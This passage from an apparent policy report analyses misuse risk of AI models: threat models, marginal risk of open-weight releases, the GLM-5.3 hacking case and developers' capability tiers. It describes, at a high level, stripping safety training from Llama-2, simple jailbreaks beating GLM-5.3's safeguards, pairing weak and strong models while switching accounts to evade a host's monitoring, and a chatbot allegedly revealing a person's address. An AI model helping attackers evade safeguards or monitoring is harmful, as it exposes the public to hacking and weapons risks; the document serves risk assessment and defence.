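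| Where they would otherwise fail | Building such a model from scratch | The weak model lacks the ability and the strong one refuses | An attack costs too much or is too difficult |
| Remaining safeguards | None inside the model | The strong model's refusals and its host's monitoring | Defences run by governments and others |

OpenAI assumes an attacker who can collect specialised data and do a lot of further training, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption keeps the threat model focused on people who would gain from the release, since anyone who could build an equally good model would not need OpenAI's. The attacker may not be the person who does the harm, because an expert could retrain the model and share it with novices who could not do the work themselves. OpenAI's assumptions therefore make sense even for biology, where its main concern is novices,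 and the study gives an upper estimate of what a novice might get hold of.

Brown and colleagues' attacker has a different problem, because the weak model will answer anything but lacks the knowledge for hard tasks, while the strong model has the knowledge but refuses. The attacker tries to get useful work out of the strong model without its host noticing. To measure how much the strong model helps, the researchers take the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes and subtract the share that the weak model completes alone. The tasks have to be too hard for the weak model, because otherwise it would do well alone and the strong model would appear to add nothing.

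With this attacker, a developer can no longer judge an open-weight model only by what it can do alone. A weak model without refusals might be harmless by itself but still help someone misuse a stronger one. The company hosting the stronger model has a chance to intervene because it can follow what a customer does over time. Brown and colleagues mention people who used language models at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. A request for help with a cover letter looks innocent, so the company would have to consider many requests together to notice the fraud. The attacker can try to avoid detection by switching accounts.

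Chan and colleagues considered groups that already want to carry out an attack, such as one with chemical weapons. They assumed that cheaper fine-tuning changes how much an attack costs these groups, but not how much they want to attack. Each group weighs the costs against what it hopes to gain, so if costs fall, some groups that would have held back will go ahead. In the formula, this raises the chance that each group tries. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps governments watch and deter such groups, but Chan and colleagues argued that it would help the attackers more. The researchers also expected people to share the cost of training, which would produce more models than anyone could check for dangerous abilities, some of them from anonymous developers.

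Chan and colleagues treated risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is how severe and common the sources of harm are, exposure is how far people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer as a result. They argued only that hazard would rise, so better defences could still keep the total risk down. They did not think the models of 2023 were much help with chemical weapons, and expected their argument to apply more to later models. They also weighed the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, including independent safety research and a wider spread of power over AI.

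### The novice in biology and the gang in cybercrime

The typical biological threat model is about someone who wants to start an outbreak but has never worked in a laboratory. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people usually gain through years of practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot study of whether AI can make up for missing tacit knowledge. People with no laboratory experience tried a common but complex task, some with an AI system and the internet and others with the internet alone. The researchers watched them in a real laboratory because a model that does well on written questions may still fail to get a beginner through the practical work.

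Lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to an attack. NIST distinguishes technical barriers, such as laboratory skill, from operational ones, such as money, premises and suppliers that screen their customers. It thinks AI may help more readily with technical barriers than with obstacles such as obtaining specialised equipment. Some barriers are psychological. If a model makes the work look manageable, a person who would have given up on the idea may decide to start, or may no longer need an accomplice who could go to the police.

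An organised criminal group already knows how to break into networks but often lacks time and staff. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. Such groups can also tolerate a model that makes mistakes, because an experienced hacker sees at once when a program doesn't work and asks for another. A beginner in a laboratory may wait days for a result and then have no idea which step went wrong, so a model has to be far more reliable to be useful to them.

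The same model can therefore be tolerable under one threat model but not the other. Suppose a model can write and correct hacking programs all day but gives poor advice about laboratory work. Releasing it would add little biological risk, because the biology novice would still fail, but the criminal group might use it to attack ten times as many businesses. The risks would be reversed for a model that gave good laboratory advice but was bad at programming.

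The size of the harm also matters. Few people would object to a model that raised a novice's chance of carrying out a ransom attack on a shop by one in a thousand, but people might well object if it raised the chance of causing an epidemic by the same amount. A developer that has checked only one of these threat models has no grounds for calling the model safe to release.

Biological attacks and cybercrime can each involve several types of attacker. For biology, NIST lists a person with limited expertise, a lone scientist with a doctorate and an organised violent group with some funding. In cybercrime, the FBI said that Artex let people with minimal technical skill run complex operations. Across nine cases, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more. It is safer to consider several types of attacker for each kind of harm than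 to assume that biological attackers are beginners and hackers are professionals.

### Bias, blind spots and guesswork

Whoever draws up a threat model chooses the attacker, and that choice can decide the result. A company that wants to release a model can assume a clumsy attacker who gives up after a week, while someone who wants to stop the release can assume a genius with unlimited money. OpenAI both chose the attacker for its gpt-oss study and decided to release the model. To its credit, it chose a strong attacker, but another company could choose a weak one to make its own model look safe.

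The best protection is to write the threat model before anyone knows how the model will perform, as NIST recommends. NIST also recommends that developers record how they chose their threat profiles and why they believe the list covers enough. A developer that dropped an inconvenient attacker from its list would then have to explain why. Developers should base the profiles on real cases, data or expert opinion, and compare their past predictions with what happened after earlier releases.

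But the guidance is voluntary and still a draft, since the latest version in NIST's list of AI announcements as of December 2026 is the second public one, from January 2025. It also advises developers, with good reason, to be careful about publishing detailed scenarios for biological attacks. Outsiders may therefore see only an outline of the most important threat model and have to trust the developer about the rest.

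Threat models also miss uses that nobody thought of. A list built around weapons and hacking would not include the chatbot that allegedly posed as a professor and gave strangers her address. NIST accepts that misuse of general-purpose models is hard to anticipate. It advises developers to learn from the misuse of similar models and to keep adding to the list. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real risk after release, because attackers may continue to find new ways to misuse the model. The margin should be wider for more severe or less certain harms.

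Adding to the list is less useful once the weights are public, because a new entry can warn potential victims but the developer can't take the model back. This makes NIST's suggestion that developers offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights especially valuable. They can see what people try to do with it while they can still withdraw it. The trial won't reveal everything, because people who want to hide what they're doing may wait until they can run the model unmonitored.

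The objection that the probabilities are guesses is largely correct. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers for one kind of attack, let them discuss their disagreements, and then asked again. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over the chance of success. They also disagreed more about AI's effect when the tasks used to measure AI ability were harder. Language models used to simulate experts gave lower estimates of the total harm, with less apparent uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

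They published the figures anyway, so that experts could see where they disagree. Two people who argue about whether a model is "too dangerous" may find they disagree only about how many criminals would use it. Developers can also use the numbers to see which guesses matter. If a release looks acceptable even with the most pessimistic plausible success rate for novices, the developer doesn't need to know that rate precisely. If the pessimistic rate would change the decision, as it might in the ransom example, the developer knows to measure novices' success next.

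Experiments can replace some of the guesses, and the laboratory pilot was an attempt to do this for beginners in biology. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), a draft about how to run such tests well. An experiment with volunteers can measure whether people succeed more often with a model's help, but not how many people outside the laboratory would want to start an epidemic. For that, NIST's guidance on misuse directs developers to government agencies, which know more about dangerous groups and past incidents. Even these agencies have little evidence, because there have been few chemical or biological attacks.

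## What a release adds to the danger that already exists

In the summer of 2026, a criminal who wanted help with hacking could download GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. We can judge the danger of the new release by counting everything a criminal could do with GLM-5.3, or only what he could not already do with GLM-5.2 and his other tools.

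A model's absolute risk is the total harm we should expect from its misuse, whatever else is available. Its marginal risk is the harm we should expect if the developer publishes the model, minus the harm we should expect if the developer doesn't. This is the subtraction in the expected-harm formula.

### How the two measures can disagree

Suppose fraudsters use a large new model in 1,000 successful scams a year, but would have managed 980 of them with models they already had. The model's absolute risk is 1,000 scams a year and its marginal risk is 20. Another developer publishes a small model that writes well in a language no earlier model could handle. Fraudsters use it in 50 successful scams a year, none of which would have happened otherwise, so its absolute and marginal risks are both 50. The small model's marginal risk is therefore two and a half times the large model's, even though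 its absolute risk is one-twentieth as large.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model has good reason to look at marginal risk, because that is the risk its decision changes. But a bank deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs to know the total risk, because its customers lose the same money whether or not the fraudster could have used another model.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, meaning the tools we assume people would have without the release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing a new open-weight model with existing tools and with closed models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that outperform the best closed ones. That rule may be too lenient, because an open release can add a lot of risk even if the model doesn't outperform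 closed ones. A criminal can do more with a model on his own computer than with an equally capable closed model behind filters and account checks.

### Six steps for estimating the difference

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. For example, a developer might apply them before publishing a model that writes excellent Hungarian, if it worries that people will use the model to fake messages from banks.

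1. Specify the threat model. A gang sends Hungarian pensioners messages that seem to come from their bank and ask for a password.
2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. The gang may already write such messages with a translator or a hosted chatbot.
3. Examine the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and the delays that banks impose on unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The developer could test whether the new model's messages fool more people, or cost less to write, than the ones the gang can already produce.
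5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. If spam filters mainly check the sender and the link, better Hungarian won't get more messages through.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example that cheaper messages would not lead the gang to send more of them.

Defences appear twice because a new risk can still be easy to stop. If the banks' existing checks would catch the extra fraud, the marginal risk is small even though the model writes better messages than anything before it.

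Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found too little research to say how much risk open-weight models added to existing technology, and found that researchers who disagreed had often studied different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one person might show that a model gives dangerous instructions while another points out that a library has the same instructions, and both can be right. The lack of evidence doesn't show that the models add no risk, and the review covered research on models much weaker than those of 2026.

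### What goes wrong without a baseline

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked hackathon participants to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which scientists have reconstructed (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). Participants typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version with its safety training removed, nicknamed "Spicy", gave some participants nearly all the key information they would need to obtain the virus.

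The exercise shows that removing the refusals made the model reveal much more. But no group of participants worked with the internet alone, so we don't know how much of the same information they would have found with a search engine. The model may have added almost nothing or a great deal. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however strong the safeguards. That may be true, but their exercise could not show how much of this ability people would have gained anyway.

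Uplift trials like the laboratory pilot fill this gap because the researchers give some randomly chosen volunteers only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much larger laboratory trial, in which 153 novices tried a series of tasks that together resemble the work of recreating a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

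The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, though this too could have been luck. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

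*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a far larger effect on tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About 90 per cent of those with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Models apparently help beginners much less with carrying out a step in the lab than with working out which step comes next. Both studies used models that are now out of date, so newer ones may help more.

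Even a good trial of this kind may have the wrong baseline for a decision about release. It measures how much AI helps people who already have the internet, but a novice in late 2026 who can't get a new model can download an older one. The developer would learn more by giving one group the new model and another group the best model already available for download. If both groups did equally well, the release would add little danger, even if both did far better than people without AI.

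### "Others already offer this"

Many developers could defend a release by saying that it changes little because people can already get something similar. This is the replaceability argument. It has three premises:

1. People can already get a model that gives the same help.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new model would misuse the existing one instead.
3. The release doesn't increase harm in some other way, for example by making misuse cheaper or encouraging new people to try it.

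If all three premises are true, the release adds little harm. They are most plausible for a model that does nothing new, such as the tenth slightly altered copy of an old model, and much less plausible for the first safety-stripped copy of a new and stronger one.

The premise that a dangerous capability is already available is often false when the existing model is closed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, but gave access only to selected defenders. A criminal without access to Mythos Preview would gain this capability if another company published an equally capable model.

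If a new model were not released, some people who would have used it may also not switch to an older one. A professional gang will look for the best available model and probably find it, but a teenager who comes across a new model on a popular website might never have gone looking for an older one.

A model can add risk without any new ability if it makes attacks cheaper, because an attacker who pays less per attempt can afford more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the cost of running one long simulated attack on different models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

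Some developers might argue instead that a rival will soon publish an equivalent model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) does point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. But even if a rival will soon publish, the people harmed by an earlier release in the meantime are still worse off. And if two companies each publish because they expect the other to do so, both predictions come true, when perhaps neither would have if both companies had waited.

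If criminals could simply use another model, so could most of the researchers, clinics and small businesses that the developer hopes to help, which means the release also adds less benefit. A developer who says its model adds no danger because equivalents exist therefore can't take full credit for the good that people do with the model.

### How small additions build up

Several releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and every developer agrees to publish a model only if it would raise that number by no more than 5 per cent. Each developer measures the increase from the level just before its own release. Suppose also that every release adds exactly 5 per cent.

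| Release | Attacks a year before it | Attacks a year after it | Passes the 5 per cent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 105 | Yes |
| 5th | 122 | 128 | Yes |
| 10th | 155 | 163 | Yes |
| 20th | 253 | 265 | Yes |

After twenty releases, attacks have risen by 165 per cent, though no developer has broken the rule. Each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the baseline doesn't fall if people later decide that an earlier release was a mistake.

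The developers could avoid this by also agreeing on a ceiling, such as 150 attacks a year. The eighth release would bring the total to 148, and the ninth would exceed the ceiling. The ninth developer might reasonably complain that its model is no worse than the eight before it. A fishing boat that arrives after the fleet has used up its quota is in the same position, and most of us accept that it has to go home.

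This example assumes that defences stay the same. If businesses improve their security between releases, attacks may fall even as models get better, and a release that looked dangerous could be tolerable months later. A developer therefore needs to estimate both how much harm its own release would add and how much has already built up.

A single comparison on release day can also become outdated. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its refusals. Other people's fine-tuning could weaken its protections further. The framework proposes that developers define triggers for new evaluations. The results would also give the next developer a more accurate baseline.

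### Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a good case for trying out these ideas because several organisations tested it and people could already download its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had released on June 16, 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

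On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company therefore planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

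*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. According to the same article, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is in the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication.

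Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them with very few conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A two-week delay gives partners time to find and repair some weaknesses, but anyone can get the model afterwards.

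In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos at turning software flaws into working attacks. According to AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent.

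Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to closed models, and benefits if customers and governments come to distrust open-weight ones. Its findings also support its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. These interests are a reason to look for outside confirmation, and other testers have provided some. CAISI and Irregular, an AI security company that published its results in October, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable.

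Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It moved between machines in the simulated networks and repaired its own programs when they failed. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 may therefore be close to the best closed models at a single step, such as writing an exploit, but well behind them at completing a whole attack.

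Irregular tested the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai had officially released, and it refused none of the tasks. A version with its safety training removed would therefore have added little to the risk of hacking. It could still have added risk in other areas if the official version refused requests there.

Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about some of the high scores. In separate tests, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so remembering code doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better than its rivals.

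To judge the marginal risk of GLM-5.3, we need to compare it with GLM-5.2, which criminals could already download. The closest comparison comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On this evidence, the replaceability argument fails for GLM-5.3, because the existing open-weight model was much weaker and the closed models that matched or beat GLM-5.3 had stronger safeguards or restricted access.

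### How far open-weight models lag behind

If open-weight models are several months behind closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards. AISI measured the lag in hacking ability by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates.

AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those for someone with more than ten years' experience. It also used simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

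| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

AISI's overall estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that did well on them might fail against a company with a competent security team. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

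The research group Epoch AI put the lag for GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months, based on its own index of hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). CAISI's figure for the same model differs by two or three months, probably because the two organisations used different tests. Anyone who plans around the lag should use the shorter estimate, since preparing too late does more damage than preparing too early.

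A lag of a few months may also offer limited reassurance. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Less than five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits by Anthropic's measure.

A model's danger may depend more on how many criminal tasks it can help with than on how well it does any one of them. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a privately run AI agent could help with many of them. A hacker could manage a team of agents that break into networks and spread through them while he does something else. If Saxe is right, a model can add a lot of risk well before it matches the best closed models.

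### Whether the predicted harm arrived

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI on the website Interconnects, argued in early October 2026 that the release of GLM-5.3 had done little publicly visible damage. Z.ai had published the weights more than a month earlier. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more cyberattacks, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than fundamentally changed the situation.

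Lambert treated the warnings about open-weight models as a prediction that events could prove wrong. That is a fair test, but a month is a short time. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, and victims may not discover a break-in for weeks. Özcan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far should not count as evidence of safety.

By the end of October, Lambert was less confident. Researchers had disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, including some in the programming language PHP, and people had begun to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. But he thought the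 word still suited people who, like him, had expected AI to bring a difficult period. He also acknowledged that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

Lambert still thought people overestimated what a single discovery could do. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would have to get victims to visit the site. His point is reasonable, though fraudsters are already good at getting people to open links.

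The events of October don't settle the argument about open-weight models. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the critical PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models, so the flaws would have come to light without GLM-5.3. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported began in September, soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. That timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having added to the danger, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened with older models.

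### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Z.ai said its testing found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company also offered to scan open-source projects for the volunteers who maintain them, many of whom could not afford a security audit.

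A model with few refusals can be especially useful in an emergency. Axios reported that Hugging Face, the victim of a break-in involving OpenAI's models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate after safeguards had stopped leading US models from helping. Hugging Face could also run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which matters to an organisation that has just lost control of some of its data and doesn't want to send more to another company.

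As with harm, we should count only the benefits that defenders could not have got otherwise. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic never published. Z.ai's partners could use GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require public weights. Publication adds help for defenders whom no company has selected, such as a small hospital's only security officer or a researcher in a country where Anthropic has no partners.

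Some commentators think that governments can't keep capable models away from criminals and should concentrate on defence instead. Lawfare published an argument that this is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their desk. Better security is worth having whatever developers decide to publish, but it takes time. Each month before a capable model becomes public gives defenders more time to find flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them, since a fix doesn't protect a hospital that still runs last year's software.

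## What a model's safety level is and how it is decided

A developer that wants to give defenders time before it publishes a model has to decide which models are dangerous enough to hold back. Several large AI companies do this by sorting models into tiers based on what the models could do. A model's safety level is its tier, together with the safeguards that the tier requires.

People also call a model "safe" when it behaves well on safety tests, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. A model can do very well on these tests and still belong in a high tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests with prompts written to trick it into helping with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Yet Astra is the first model OpenAI has put in its highest tier for hacking, because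 it is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding security flaws and turning them into attacks.

A model's tier depends on how much its capabilities could help an attacker, regardless of whether it refuses harmful requests. A model that refused every such request could therefore still belong in the top tier, while a small model that answers everything may belong in the lowest tier if its answers are useless to an attacker.

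Refusals can also make a capable model look weak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 per cent, well below OpenAI's warning line of 80 per cent, but it refused to answer many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. That figure is deliberately pessimistic, since Astra would probably have got some of those answers wrong.

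The adjustment does not help with a model that refuses everything. Such a model would score zero before the adjustment and 100 per cent after it, and OpenAI would learn nothing from either number. OpenAI therefore also tests a helpful-only version when it measures abilities that it has trained its models to refuse to use.

### Three companies' tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could create a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical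 one. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it still used these thresholds for Astra.

In 2023, an Anthropic AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and its safeguards, but from October 2024 it described only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses the term only for protections the company already has in place. Anthropic had found that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid. ASL-3 now refers to a package that includes filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security measures to protect the weights.

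The policy has four capability thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- the ability to sabotage important work, in a system that people rely on heavily
- the automation of research, for now meaning AI research

None of the four formal thresholds covers hacking, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A company can therefore restrict a model because of a danger that its thresholds don't cover.

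Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches one of these levels when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to prevent it. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Google also sets lower alert thresholds so that it gets a warning before a model reaches a level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert for hacking, but Google judged that the model had not reached the level.

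A model's safety level also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compares the help a novice could get from a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed date, a developer can't place a new model below the threshold merely because earlier releases already made the same help easy to get, so small additions that each look harmless are counted together.

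All these schemes deal with very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could help thousands of fraudsters steal pensioners' savings and still fall below every threshold.

### How OpenAI decided Astra's level in biology

OpenAI put Astra in the High tier for biology and chemistry, but not in the Critical tier. It started from a threat model, which for the High threshold is a novice who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI thinks such a person would often fail at the laboratory work because they lack tacit knowledge and can't tell why an experiment has gone wrong.

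OpenAI then used proxy tests, which measure skills that the dangerous task would also require. It ran four for the High threshold. For three, it set the warning line at roughly the score that only one in five human experts exceeds. For the fourth, a test of hands-on knowledge, it used the score experts would get if they gave the majority's answer to each question.

| Test | Warning line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
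|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons (60 questions) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (156 questions) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra exceeded three of the four lines, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI considered these results alongside outside testing and earlier laboratory trials and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. It added that further trials might change the conclusion, which is a real possibility because the laboratory trial with 153 novices was inconclusive.

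For the Critical threshold, OpenAI considered an expert who wants to design something new, or a model that could do all the work itself. It ran four other tests, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data that Astra could not have memorised. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function.

Expert judgement played a larger part here because OpenAI had no obvious human score to use as a warning line. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the lines for the new tests, and called its choices preliminary. Astra scored below the line on all four tests. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 against a line of 0.60, with 1 being a perfect prediction.

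A low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time might improve them. To allow for this, it counted refusals as correct answers in the High tests and ran a helpful-only version on the new Critical tests. The helpful-only version scored slightly lower on the protein test, at 0.35, so refusals probably didn't lower Astra's score there.

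Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold difference in the scale of training between the models it had tested and a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing could not yet support such precision.

After the tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve.

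Because Astra is rated High in biology, OpenAI had to protect the model's weights and guard against misuse before release. The safeguards are largely refusals, blocked answers and account bans. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, and the safeguards give it many chances to interrupt that help.

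### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

Often a developer can neither show that a model has a dangerous ability nor rule it out. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons.

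OpenAI's decision about Astra's hacking ability went through both stages. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

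OpenAI then looked for positive evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that researchers had disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

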